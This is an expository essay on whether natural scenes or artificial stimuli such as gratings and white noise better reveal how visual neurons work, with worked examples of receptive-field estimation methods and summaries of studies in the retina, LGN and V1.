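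Olshausen's argument is more persuasive for the cortex than for the stages before it. He notes that a linear model of an LGN neuron predicts nearly every burst of activity during a natural film. Its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts, which gain control can often correct. Models of V1 neurons miss some bursts and predict others that don't occur. He doubts that adding gain control or a better output curve would fix this, and suspects that the neuron's response depends on the activity of the network around it. Even in the retina, concepts derived from simple stimuli need to be checked under natural ones, and *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes (2022)* describes a growing effort to do so.

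### What the experimenter leaves out

A set of gratings can show how a cell responds to orientation and spatial frequency, but it can't reveal a preference for something that no grating contains. Olshausen also suspects that the choice of stimuli shapes the categories physiologists use. He asks whether simple and complex cells are distinct classes or whether the distinction arises from testing cells with bars of light. He also questions the idea that V1 cells detect edges, since computer vision researchers had failed to extract even the outline of an object with filters of this kind. Images come from surfaces in a three-dimensional world, often partly hidden behind one another. V1 may help to infer those surfaces, but experiments that use only flat, isolated patterns are unlikely to show whether it does.

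The argument is strongest for discovery, because a film can include occlusion, shadow and texture without anyone having thought of them. But a later analysis still has to pick them out, and a physiologist who models the film as a set of oriented filters will learn only about those filters. Researchers also edit their natural stimuli. Felsen and colleagues discarded near-duplicates, gave every patch the same contrast and showed the patches in random order, which removed the continuity of natural vision.

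Natural stimuli also lack things that no one meant to exclude. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* reports a recent example from the cells that carry the retina's output to the brain. Many of these cells combine light nonlinearly over regions smaller than their receptive fields. Researchers can use white noise to find the best scale for modelling this, because blurring the noise at different scales changes how well the model predicts the response. With a natural film, blurring either made no difference or made the predictions worse. This is probably because natural films have a 1/*f*² spectrum, with so little power in fine detail that a slight blur hardly changes them.

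A different remedy is to make controlled stimuli richer. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* starts from the same criticism of gratings, that a single orientation and spatial frequency rarely occurs alone in nature. It used moving random textures containing a range of orientations that the experimenters set.

### The 85 per cent

Olshausen and Field list five problems with the accepted view of V1: biased sampling of neurons, biased stimuli, biased theories, the interdependence of neurons and their context, and "ecological deviance", the mismatch between models' predictions and neurons' responses to natural scenes.

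The sampling problem arises because an electrode moving through the cortex picks up the neurons that fire most, and experimenters tend to pass over those that seem unresponsive. Olshausen and Field call theories biased because scientists prefer a tidy story and are more likely to report where a theory works than where it fails. Context matters because most of the input to a V1 neuron comes from within the cortex. Olshausen cites anatomical evidence that less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input in layer 4, the main input layer, comes from the LGN.

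One of his examples of ecological deviance is an experiment with Baker, Yen and Gray on anaesthetized cats. They measured receptive fields with noise and then showed natural films, including clips from *The Big Lebowski*. For most cells, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was well below 0.5. Their model left out the normalization that the standard model includes, so it wasn't a full test of existing knowledge.

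Natural scenes can't solve all five problems. To remedy biased sampling, Olshausen recommends implanted electrodes and arrays that record from many neurons in parallel, which a physiologist could also use with gratings. Nor do natural images prevent biased sampling, since Felsen and colleagues used them and still excluded every cell that fired less than one spike per second.

The estimate of 85 per cent is based on the product of two fractions. Olshausen and Field judge that physiologists have adequately sampled about 40 per cent of V1 neurons, and that models explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. The product is 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves 84 to 88 per cent unexplained.

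They reach the first fraction by estimating how many neurons physiologists miss: 5 to 10 per cent because their spikes are too small to detect, 5 to 10 per cent because they seem unresponsive, and 50 to 60 per cent because they fire too rarely. These add up to 60 to 80 per cent missed, so 40 per cent sampled is the top of the range. The 50 to 60 per cent figure is derived from estimates of the brain's energy use, which imply an average firing rate of around one spike per second, and from an assumption about how rates vary between neurons. Olshausen plots an exponential distribution, in which low rates are the most common. If the mean is one spike per second, an experimenter who overlooks every neuron firing below 0.8 spikes per second misses 55 per cent of them, but if the mean is four, which Olshausen also plots, the figure is only 18 per cent.

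The second fraction comes from recordings, but its value depends on the model and measure a researcher chooses. In the same review by Carandini and colleagues, Gallant reports that one V1 model explains about 20 per cent of the total variance and another explains about 40 per cent of the explainable variance, which excludes random variation that no model could predict. The unexplained share is 92 per cent if the second fraction is 20 per cent, and 79 per cent if it is the 52 per cent that Burg and colleagues' convolutional network later reached on still images. Rust and Movshon's objection to poor fits applies here too, since none of these models contained all the known mechanisms.

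The multiplication also assumes that physiologists understand nothing about the neurons they haven't sampled. If those neurons resembled the ones already studied, existing models would explain about 35 per cent of the responses in all of V1, leaving 65 per cent unexplained. The 85 per cent figure is therefore best read as a rough argument that much remained unknown. Even the more favourable calculations leave most of V1's activity unexplained, but this doesn't show that bars and gratings were the reason.

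### Higher visual areas

The practical case for natural stimuli is strongest beyond V1. White noise works for a simple cell because the cell's response is graded. A random patch that resembles the cell's filter even slightly makes a spike a little more likely, and averaging over thousands of patches reveals the filter. White noise fails for a neuron that responds only to a particular combination of features.

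Suppose a neuron fires only when at least 56 of the 64 squares in an 8 × 8 patch match a certain pattern of black and white. A random patch matches that well about once in 3.6 billion tries. At 100 patches per second, the experimenter would wait more than a year for one response. Real neurons in higher areas tolerate some changes in position and size, which improves the odds. But even if this neuron accepted 1,000 different patterns, the wait would be about ten hours, longer than Hubel and Wiesel kept recording from their best cell.

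Noise can also destroy the property under study. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* is about how neurons in V4, an area several stages beyond the retina, respond to a figure and the ground behind it. The usual statistical methods require uncorrelated pixels, but a figure with randomized pixels no longer looks like a figure. Correcting for the correlations afterwards doesn't help, because it removes the interior of the figure and leaves mostly its borders. The researchers therefore used patches of natural images.

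There is little disagreement that research on these areas should begin with natural stimuli. Carandini and colleagues say that characterizing such neurons with gratings could become hopeless, and that gratings might be useful only after a wide exploration with natural stimuli. Rust and Movshon concede the same point. However, modelling responses to natural images is still difficult. Gallant fitted a model based on orientation and spatial frequency to V4 responses to natural images, and it predicted only about 10 per cent of the explainable variance.

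The best reply for higher areas is that artificial stimuli need not be gratings or white noise. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes synthetic textures that share many statistics with natural ones, and noise that has the same spectrum as the textures but lacks their higher-order structure. On average, neurons in V1 fire equally to both, while neurons in V2, the next area, fire more to the textures. A photograph might have driven the V2 neurons just as well, but comparing the textures with matched noise shows that the higher-order structure made the difference.

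## Whether a receptive field can be recovered from natural images

In 2005, Rust and Movshon objected that the standard ways of estimating a filter from spikes require uncorrelated, Gaussian stimuli, which natural images are not. Physiologists already had ways around part of this problem, including one that Rust had helped to devise.

### How correlations blur the average

Consider a linear neuron, and measure brightness and firing rate as departures from their averages, so that *r* = **k** · **s**. The spike-triggered average is then proportional to the mean of the stimuli after multiplying each one by the response it produced. For pixel *i* this mean is

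⟨*s*ᵢ*r*⟩ = Σⱼ ⟨*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ⟩ *k*ⱼ

or, for all the pixels together, *C***k**. The angle brackets stand for an average over the experiment. *C* is the covariance matrix of the stimuli, a table that gives the mean product of the brightnesses of every pair of pixels. In white noise the pixels vary independently and by the same amount, so *C***k** is just **k** times a constant. In natural images, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so a pixel that has no effect on the neuron still appears in the average if its neighbour has one.

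Two pixels are enough to show this. Let each have a variance of 1, let the correlation between them be 0.8, and let the neuron respond only to the first, so that **k** = (1, 0). The average is (1, 0.8), and the second pixel seems to matter almost as much as the first. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* removes the blur. Here the inverse has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), all divided by 0.36, which gives

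first weight: (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 1

second weight: (0.8 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.36 = 0

This correction is ordinary linear regression. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons from their responses*, show that it gives the linear filter with the smallest mean squared error, whatever the stimuli. If the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them, the correction amounts to dividing by the power spectrum at each frequency. Experiments often fail to meet that condition because a short film is a small sample of natural scenes. The correlations in their 50-second film varied from place to place, so they needed the full matrix of correlations. They tested three estimates for one V1 neuron by predicting its responses to new natural films. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses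 was 0.48 for the uncorrected average, 0.67 after division by the spectrum and 0.84 after the full correction.

### The price of the correction

A real recording contains a limited number of spikes, so the measured average is never exact. Suppose it is (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 0.8). The same correction now gives about (0.78, 0.28), so an error of 0.1 in one measured number produces errors of about −0.22 and +0.28 in the corrected numbers.

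This happens because the two pixels nearly always brighten and darken together, which leaves little evidence about their separate effects. Multiplying a filter by *C* multiplies the sum of its two weights by 1.8 but the difference between them by only 0.2. The correction therefore multiplies the measured difference, and any error in it, by five. The difference in the faulty average is 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the recovered difference is 0.5 instead of 1.

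Fine detail varies too little in natural images. Since power falls as 1/*f*², a component with 16 cycles across the image has 1/256 of the power of a component with one cycle. If the limited number of spikes is the only source of error, an experimenter needs 256 times as many spikes to measure the filter equally well at the higher frequency.

The usual remedy is regularization, which covers any rule that stops poorly sampled components from dominating the estimate. Theunissen and colleagues discard every component whose variance is below a certain fraction of the largest, and they choose the fraction whose filter best predicts responses kept out of the fit. With two pixels, this could mean discarding the difference and keeping the sum. The faulty average (1, 0.9) then gives a filter of about (0.53, 0.53). Small errors now have little effect, but the estimate is spread evenly over both pixels,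 and a longer recording will not change that unless the experimenter relaxes the rule.

A filter can predict responses to natural images well and still describe the receptive field poorly, so testing it on more natural images may not expose the distortion. For example, when the two pixels have a correlation of 0.8, a filter of (0.5, 0.5) accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the responses of the neuron whose true filter is (1, 0), but it accounts for only 50 per cent when the pixels are uncorrelated.

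Theunissen and colleagues demonstrated this kind of distortion with a simulated auditory neuron whose filter was a single sharp peak at 2 kHz. They tried to recover the peak from the neuron's responses to zebra finch songs, speech and trains of short tones. All three gave smeared versions of it because none contained changes rapid enough to define so sharp a peak. They warn that filters measured with different stimulus ensembles may differ only because the ensembles sample different things.

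### Adding a nonlinearity

The output curve of the linear-nonlinear model does no harm to the estimate if the stimuli are Gaussian. For Gaussian stimuli and any smooth response *F*(**s**),

⟨*s*ᵢ*F*⟩ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ ⟨∂*F*/∂*s*ⱼ⟩

In the linear-nonlinear model, *F* = *f*(**k** · **s**), so the slope of *F* with respect to pixel *j* is *k*ⱼ times the slope of *f*. The average is therefore still *C***k** times a constant, and multiplying it by the inverse of *C* recovers the direction of **k**. This identity does not generally hold for other kinds of stimuli.

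The spike-triggered average can point in the wrong direction even when the pixels are uncorrelated. For example, an experiment might use four equally frequent two-pixel stimuli: (3, 1), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−3, −1). Both pixels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, and their correlation is zero, so the covariance correction has nothing to remove. The neuron has the filter (1, 0) and fires only when the filter's output is above 2. Only the first stimulus makes it fire, so the spike-triggered average is (3, 1). The second pixel appears to have a third of the influence of the first, although it has none. A longer experiment would give the same result. A linear neuron with the same filter would have given the correct direction, because the error requires both a nonlinearity and non-Gaussian stimuli.

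Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, measured the size of this error in a simulated simple cell shown 30 × 30 pixel patches of photographs. To remove sampling noise, they calculated the average from the exact firing rates, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The overlap between the corrected average and the true filter was only 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are at right angles. The correction worked for Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so the failure came from the photographs' higher-order structure rather than from correlations between pairs of pixels.

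### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek's alternative does without the average. For any candidate filter **v**, they compute its output *x* for every stimulus in the experiment and compare two histograms. One shows how often each output occurs overall, and the other shows how often it occurs just before a spike. If **v** is irrelevant to the neuron, the histograms are the same. The more they differ, the more the filter's output reveals about when the neuron fires. The measure of the difference is the information per spike, in bits:

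*I*(**v**) = Σₓ *P*(*x* | spike) log₂ [*P*(*x* | spike) / *P*(*x*)]

Suppose a cell fires in exactly the quarter of a film's frames where its true filter has the highest output. Those top-quarter outputs are four times as common before a spike as overall, so the information along the true filter is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For a poorer candidate filter, the spikes might be spread evenly over the top half of outputs, which gives 1 bit. An unrelated filter gives 0 bits.

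The maximally informative dimension is the filter for which *I*(**v**) is largest. A computer starts from a guess, such as one of the frames of the film, and changes the weights step by step to raise the information. It occasionally accepts a change that lowers the information, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. The method doesn't require Gaussian stimuli, because it compares whole distributions, not just their means. It also doesn't assume a shape for the output curve, which is proportional to the ratio of the two histograms.

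For the simulated simple cell, the filter found by the new method had an overlap of 0.92 with the true filter. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek also simulated an auditory neuron's responses to a recording of English prose and another of Russian prose. The spike-triggered average differed between the two languages even though the neuron was the same. The most informative filters, however, matched each other and the true filter almost perfectly.

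This accuracy requires a lot of data. The simulated simple cell fired about 50,000 spikes, one for every 20 frames, so the simulation used a million frames, which would take more than nine hours to show at 30 frames a second. The shortfall in the overlap is of the order of *D*/(2*N*), where *D* is the number of pixels and *N* the number of spikes. The formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its size, since it gives 0.009 for 900 pixels and 50,000 spikes, while the simulation fell short by 0.08. Twice as many pixels require twice as many spikes, and a filter that covers ten successive frames requires ten times as many. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek point out that the error is of the same order as that of the spike-triggered average with Gaussian stimuli, so most of the data is needed because the filter is large, whatever method is used to fit it.

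Real experiments work with less data by using coarser images or adding assumptions. In *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (2016), Sharpee describes a typical set of natural films for one neuron as 300 segments of 100 frames. These 30,000 frames take about 17 minutes to show. To fit models of V4 neurons to so little data, her group assumed that a neuron responds to the same two features at every position in its receptive field.

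Recovering a receptive field is also harder when the neuron depends on more than one filter. An experimenter can show the same film many times to measure how much information each spike carries about the whole stimulus, without assuming any model. If the best single filter captures less than this, the neuron must depend on something else, and the next step is to search for two filters together. For a simulated complex cell that needed two filters, the best single filter captured about 60 per cent of the information. The best pair captured about 90 per cent, which matched the true pair within the margin of error. Correlations in natural scenes are so strong that a randomly chosen filter also had a high probability of capturing 60 per cent. With correlated stimuli, a search for too few filters can also settle on one that is partly outside the set the neuron uses.

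### Adaptation or bias

Physiologists who measured the same neuron with natural and artificial stimuli often obtained different filters. This can happen in at least three ways. The estimate may be biased, as in the four-stimulus example. The neuron may adapt, changing its filter to suit the current stimuli. Or the neuron may follow a fixed rule that is too complicated for the model, so that the model's best fit depends on the stimuli. For example, a straight line fitted to the curve *r* = *s*² has a slope of about 2 near *s* = 1 and about 6 near *s* = 3.

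Early comparisons in hearing could not separate these explanations. Theunissen's group reported in 2000 that songbird neurons could have quite different filters for songs and for artificial sounds. In the 2001 paper, they describe seven neurons in the auditory forebrain of three birds, which heard zebra finch songs and tone pips with a matched power spectrum. The filters for the two kinds of sound clearly differed. They attribute this to nonlinear responses such as adaptation, arguing that the two sets of sounds had equivalent correlations. But their correlation matrices show strong correlations between all frequency bands in the songs and only weak ones in the tone pips. They also used the linear correction, which can be biased when a nonlinear neuron responds to non-Gaussian sounds.

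In *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields*, Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) estimated filters for cells in auditory cortex from two kinds of sound: calls of the animals' own species, and artificial ripples that matched the calls in spectral content, average power and modulation. They used a simulated linear neuron as a control. For many cells, the two filters differed in preferred frequency, delay and bandwidth by more than the simulation predicted, so estimation error in a linear neuron can't explain the differences. The control is less informative about the bias that a nonlinearity would introduce.

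Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) were the first to apply maximally informative dimensions to real neurons, in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*. They recorded from 40 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats while showing white noise and natural scenes with the same average brightness and contrast. With white noise, the most informative filter and the spike-triggered average should agree, and in 31 of the cells they did not differ significantly. With natural scenes the two disagreed, and in all 40 cells the corrected spike-triggered average was less like the white-noise filter than the most informative filter was. Some of the apparent effect of natural scenes was therefore an artefact of the linear method. In *On the Importance of Static Nonlinearity in Estimating Spatiotemporal Neural Filters with Natural Stimuli* (2008), Sharpee, Miller and Stryker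 found real differences between noise and natural filters in cat simple cells, but linear estimates exaggerated them.

After removing this bias, Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues still found a significant difference in every cell. The preferred orientation did not shift systematically, and the preferred spatial frequency shifted only slightly. The main change was at low spatial frequencies, where cells became less sensitive to patterns that were common in the current stimuli. Coarse, slowly changing patterns are more common in natural scenes than in white noise, and the cells were less sensitive to them during natural scenes. For patterns that flickered ten times a second, white noise had more power at nearly all spatial frequencies, and the cells were more sensitive to these patterns during natural scenes.

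This is roughly what efficient coding predicts. If a component of the stimulus doubles in strength, halving the filter's sensitivity to it keeps the neuron's output in the same range. For two Gaussian ensembles, a neuron optimal for one could stay optimal for the other by adjusting its sensitivity this way at every frequency. The cat neurons did so only at low spatial frequencies, and the researchers could only speculate about why. Still, on data not used for fitting, each filter carried more information about responses to its own ensemble than about responses to the other.

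The filters might have differed between the two ensembles because the neurons followed a complicated but fixed rule, not because they adapted. This was plausible because the best single filter captured only about 35 per cent of the information in a cell's spikes. Under a fixed rule, however, the best filter would not keep changing after a new ensemble had begun. Measuring a filter required about five minutes of data, which was too slow to follow most adaptation, so the researchers kept one filter constant and measured how much information its output carried about the spikes. This required only about 30 seconds of data. The amount of information changed over periods from 40 seconds to many minutes, and this gradual change is the best evidence that the neurons themselves adapt. An experiment that switches between noise and photographs every few seconds may therefore not measure the filter that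 either would produce on its own.

A model with a single filter could still miss part of the change. Almasi, Sun and colleagues studied the same question in V1 with models that pass the outputs of several filters through nonlinearities, in *How do stimulus statistics change the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex?* (2019). For a version presented at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), they matched the contrast of white Gaussian noise and natural scenes. In their full 2022 report, natural scenes revealed filters in cat V1 cells that noise had not.

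### Changes before the cortex

The cortex may inherit some of these changes from earlier stages. To separate the effects of contrast from those of correlation, Lesica, Jin and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptation to stimulus contrast and correlations during natural visual stimulation*, fitted linear-nonlinear models to responses to natural films and white noise at high and low contrast. According to *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), that study found that receptive fields in the cat's LGN were larger and had stronger surrounds under natural films.

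Vystrčilová and colleagues looked for the same changes in the retina. They analysed the responses of 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas to white noise and then to a natural film with simulated eye movements. They modelled each receptive field as a centre minus a broader surround, and fitted the filter and the output curve together. Fitting them together avoids the bias of the linear correction if the linear-nonlinear model is right. The surround was stronger under the film in all four groups of cells. The centre grew significantly only in the 51 OFF midget cells, small cells that respond to darkening. Filters fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to the other less well, even after the researchers refitted the timing and the output curve.

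A stronger surround should help remove the correlations in a natural film, because it subtracts the average brightness of the neighbourhood. Vystrčilová and colleagues tested this by passing the film through the measured filters and checking how far its spectrum moved towards a flat one. For ON parasol cells, which are larger cells that respond to brightening, the white-noise filters moved the spectrum 3 per cent of the way and the film filters moved it 10 per cent. The effect was negligible in the other three groups. An artificial filter designed to flatten the spectrum moved it 88 per cent of the way. So the surrounds changed in the direction that efficient coding predicts, but in most cells they removed very little of the correlation.

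Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt, but their evidence is weaker than that from the cat. They acknowledge that they had no third stimulus to probe the cells in both states, and they did not follow the change over time. The noise always came first, so any slow change in the isolated retina would look like an effect of the film. The film was also 25 per cent dimmer, although they note that dimmer light normally weakens the surround. Another possible explanation is that the film constrains the filter less tightly. They reply that ganglion cells are known to have surrounds, and that the absence of surrounds in the noise filters suggests that the cells do not use them under noise.

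A fixed nonlinearity could also produce part of the difference. The recordings came from *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*. That study extended the linear-nonlinear model with a measure of fine contrast within the receptive field, which a linear filter misses. Noise and natural films differ greatly in fine contrast, so a cell with a fixed nonlinearity could still yield a different filter for each.

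### What remains of the objection

These methods answer the statistical part of Rust and Movshon's objection. A physiologist can use them to recover a filter from natural images even though the images are correlated and non-Gaussian, and without knowing the neuron's output curve in advance. The results also do not have to reflect the stimuli more than the neuron. Sharpee points out that the same natural stimuli yield a preference for straight contours in V1 and for curved ones in V4, which would be hard to explain if the images had imposed the preference.

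Rust and Movshon also said that an analyst who corrects for the structure of natural images must make an assumption about the computation being studied. This is still true, but the assumption is now weaker. The method of maximally informative dimensions assumes that the response depends on only a few filters, and Sharpee, Rust and Bialek expected it to be most useful for ten or fewer. Divisive normalization pools the outputs of many filters, so a neuron with strong gain control may not satisfy this assumption. Even a complete set of filters would not identify the mechanism behind a suppressive pattern. Nor can any analysis separate two features that always occur together in the film.

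Adaptation complicates the objection in a way that favours natural stimuli. If a V1 neuron changes its filter to suit what the animal has seen over the past few minutes, white noise accurately measures a filter that the neuron may not use in ordinary vision. To learn what the neuron does with natural scenes, a physiologist has to measure it while it is adapted to them. But comparing its responses to white noise and natural scenes can't show what causes the change, because the two differ in both their power spectrum and their higher-order structure. Separating these possible causes would take an artificial stimulus, such as Gaussian noise with the power spectrum of natural scenes.

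## Whether models fitted to one kind of stimulus predict responses to another

A neuron's filter depends partly on what the animal has been watching, so a model fitted to responses to gratings may fail to predict responses to films, and vice versa. Researchers can measure this failure by fitting a model to one kind of stimulus and testing it on the other. Defenders of natural and of artificial stimuli both accept this test. Rust, Dan, Gallant and Olshausen held different views in 2005 about how well physiologists understood V1, but all four co-wrote the review by Carandini and colleagues, which judges models by how well they predict responses.

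### Scoring a prediction

Researchers usually score a model by the correlation, *r*, between its predicted firing rates and those recorded for stimuli left out of the fit. They leave these stimuli out because a model with many adjustable weights can fit random variation in its own data, which will not recur. The square of *r* is the explained variance, the share of the variation in the response that the prediction accounts for after the best possible rescaling. A correlation of 0.7, for example, corresponds to an explained variance of 49 per cent.

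Because of the rescaling, correlation ignores the overall size of a prediction. If a neuron fires at 20, 40 and 60 spikes per second and the model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1, although predicting 40 every time would have given smaller errors on average. This matters when a model fitted to one kind of stimulus is tested on another, because the neuron's general sensitivity often changes between the two, and correlation doesn't measure whether the model predicted that change.

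A neuron's response also varies between showings of the same stimulus, and no model of the stimulus can predict that variation. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would reach. Suppose a neuron's average response has a variance of 40 across frames, and random variation adds 60 on each showing. A perfect model then explains 40 per cent of the variance in a single showing. Averaging over 20 showings cuts the random variance to 3, so the same model explains 40/43, or 93 per cent. A model that captures half of the predictable variance scores 20 per cent on single showings and 47 per cent on the average. Many researchers therefore report the share of the explainable variance that a model explains, which is 50 per cent in both cases.

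*Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* (David and Gallant, 2005) used this measure for 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, which watched films like those in Vinje and Gallant's experiment. David and Gallant fitted two models to about 90 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest, between five and ten seconds per neuron. A linear model, with a weight for each pixel at each moment, explained 21 per cent of the explainable variance. The other model first converted each frame into its power at each orientation and spatial frequency, which discards phase, much as the energy model of complex cells does. It explained 40 per cent, the figure Gallant reported in the 2005 review. Both models were tested on the same kind of film they were fitted to, which made prediction easier, so these scores are a useful benchmark for harder tests.

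### From gratings and noise to natural scenes

The best result for artificial stimuli comes from the LGN. Mante and colleagues built a model that begins with a linear filter and adds two fast adjustments. When the light level or the contrast around the receptive field rises, the filter becomes less sensitive and responds more quickly. The researchers estimated these effects from responses to gratings, then kept them fixed when predicting responses to the film from the cat's head and to *Tarzan*. Only the neuron's spontaneous and maximum firing rates remained free. The plain linear filter used for comparison had the same two free parameters, so any advantage of the fuller model couldn't come from having more parameters to adjust to the films.

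According to Carandini and colleagues, the fuller model corrected much of the linear filter's error in response size, generally by predicting more firing during the dark cartoon and less during the bright forest film. The real responses were still briefer than predicted, perhaps because the model had no realistic mechanism for generating spikes or bursts of spikes. The review shows the improvement in one example neuron and gives no average score. Mante, Bonin and Carandini published the full account in *Functional Mechanisms Shaping Lateral Geniculate Responses to Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2008) and concluded that insights from simple artificial stimuli largely explain responses to natural scenes as far as the LGN. The procedure that Rust and Movshon recommend therefore worked in the LGN.

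In V1 the evidence is more mixed. Smyth and colleagues (2003) mapped the receptive fields of simple cells in anaesthetized ferrets and flashed 500 photographs for a tenth of a second each. They mapped one cell with small bright and dark squares and approximated the map with an idealized striped filter that had no output curve, gain control or surround. The filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the cell's responses to the photographs, which accounts for 53 per cent of the variance. The photograph that evoked the strongest response had a border in the position expected from the map, but with light and dark reversed, and the cell fired when the photograph disappeared.

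This was the best-predicted cell in the experiment, so a linear filter usually does worse than 0.73. David Tolhurst, who took part in the experiment and wrote this section of the 2005 review, concluded that nonlinearities may shrink a simple cell's responses to photographs, but he saw little evidence that they change the basic pattern that triggers the cell. A model can get that pattern right and still predict firing rates poorly.

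A standard model failed in the retina, though one might expect the retina to be easier to model than V1. Heitman and colleagues (2016), in *Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina*, studied ON and OFF parasol cells of macaques. Their model, like the linear-nonlinear model, begins by reducing the stimulus to the output of one linear filter. Fitted to white noise, it accurately reproduced responses to white noise but did not generalize to natural images with simulated eye movements. It also failed when the researchers fitted it to the natural stimuli themselves, so fitting to white noise can't be the only reason for the failure. The model lacked something that the retina does with natural scenes.

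The model may have fallen short partly because it lacked sensitivity to fine contrast. Many ganglion cells respond when the light and dark stripes of a grating inside the receptive field swap places, even though the average brightness stays the same and a linear filter would barely respond. But *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* gives three reasons why a strong response to these gratings may not mean that the effect matters in ordinary vision. The gratings have high contrast and no coarse structure, so they expose even tiny nonlinearities. Neighbouring points in natural images are similar, so a receptive field centre may seldom contain so much contrast. The regular repetition may also push the cell into an unnatural state of adaptation.

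The review cites a case in which responses to gratings did not predict responses to natural images. Turner and Rieke (2016) found that ON parasol cells in the macaque responded nonlinearly to reversing gratings but added up light almost linearly in natural images. OFF parasol cells responded nonlinearly to both.

*Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* measures how much the effect is worth in the marmoset. The researchers took each cell's filter from white noise and refitted only the later stage of the model to each kind of stimulus. They then added a term for the contrast inside the receptive field and compared correlations on new data:

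| Cell type | Average gain on white noise | Average gain on a film |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 9% | none |
| OFF parasol | 8% | 5% |
| ON parasol | 17% | 6% |
| Large OFF | 41% | 32% |

The nonlinearity was useful for both stimuli in three of the four groups, but white noise made it seem more important than it was. The film may have contained too little fine detail for OFF midget cells, which have small receptive fields.

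During the film, the marmoset's ON parasol cells were more sensitive to local contrast than its OFF parasol cells, the reverse of what the macaque results would suggest. The two studies used different species and also different stimuli, since the marmoset film contained simulated jumps and drifts of the eye. A model that predicts responses to one kind of natural stimulus may therefore fail on another.

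*Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* compares building a model from separately measured parts to assembling Lego bricks. Another, more general obstacle to this approach is that the parts can change one another. For example, activity in the surround of a ganglion cell can make its centre add up light more linearly, and an experimenter who tests the centre alone will miss this.

### Fitting in both directions

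When a model fitted to gratings predicts responses to films poorly, the cause may be that gratings are bad for fitting or that films are hard to predict. To distinguish these explanations, researchers fit the same model to both kinds of stimulus.

In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) fitted two models to the responses of V1 neurons in awake macaques, one using films that imitated natural viewing and the other using rapid sequences of gratings. They then used both models to predict responses to a new film that also imitated natural viewing. On average, the model fitted to films predicted these responses more than twice as accurately as the model fitted to gratings, and it did better in more than three-quarters of the neurons.

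The model fitted to films was also tested on films, so its better predictions are not clear evidence in favor of natural stimuli. Carandini and colleagues report that models fitted to any one class of stimulus predicted responses within that class better than responses to the others. A third class, natural images shown in rapid succession, helped to locate the cause because it had the spatial structure of the films and the timing of the gratings. Natural timing had a large effect on the fitted filters, which showed more short-term adaptation. Natural spatial structure had a subtler effect. It left the patterns that excited a neuron much the same but changed the patterns that inhibited it in complicated ways.

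So the gratings gave a sound estimate of a neuron's preferred orientation but a poor one of its inhibition and its behaviour over time. These two errors accounted for the whole difference in predictive power. A model that did not treat time linearly might have transferred better from gratings, so Rust and Movshon's usual reply to poor fits has some merit here. But the experiment shows the practical danger of fitting a simplified model with gratings and applying it to natural vision.

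A fairer comparison needs a test that favors neither models fitted to natural stimuli nor models fitted to artificial ones. Talebi and Baker (2012) came closer to this in *Natural versus Synthetic Stimuli for Estimating Receptive Field Models*. They recorded from simple cells in area 18 of the cat, a visual area next to V1, and fitted separate models, each with a filter and an output curve, to responses to white noise, short bars and natural images. They tested every model on all three kinds of stimulus and also compared its predictions with tuning curves measured with gratings, which they had not used for fitting.

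White noise often drove the cells weakly, so the filters fitted to it were noisy. Short bars and natural images both gave clear filters and good predictions for their own kind of stimulus. Models fitted to natural images were the most robust at predicting responses to the other two kinds, and they also predicted grating tuning curves well.

A commentary on the paper, *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), argues that the fitting method may have favored natural images. Talebi and Baker started with all weights at zero and adjusted them in small steps until predictions of held-back data stopped improving. When two pixels have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the sum of their weights converges nine times as fast as the difference. Stopping early therefore leaves the weights too similar, which amounts to assuming that the filter is smooth. With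 white noise, the sum and difference converge equally fast, so stopping early shrinks the whole filter without smoothing it. Real receptive fields are fairly smooth, so the natural-image fits may have benefited from an assumption that the white-noise fits lacked.

The commentary also questions the fixed output curve. A cell's threshold and sensitivity probably change with the contrast of the stimuli, so a fair comparison would refit the curve for each kind of stimulus. The commentary nevertheless describes the results as convincing. These objections would explain a gap between natural images and white noise better than one between natural images and short bars, because the bars are spatially correlated too. The largest difference between bars and natural images concerned spatial frequency, and the commentary suggests that it may come from the frequencies each contains. If so, a richer set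 of bars might have narrowed the gap.

Results for complex cells also show that models fitted to natural images can predict tuning for gratings. Touryan and colleagues (2005) used photographs to find the pairs of filters that drive complex cells in cat V1. They used these filters to predict each cell's orientation tuning, then compared the prediction with a curve measured with drifting gratings. According to Carandini and colleagues, the predicted preferred orientation was off by 3.6 degrees on average and the predicted tuning width by 6.3 degrees. Spatial frequency tuning was harder to assess because the researchers corrected for correlations only below a chosen frequency, and that choice directly affects the predicted tuning.

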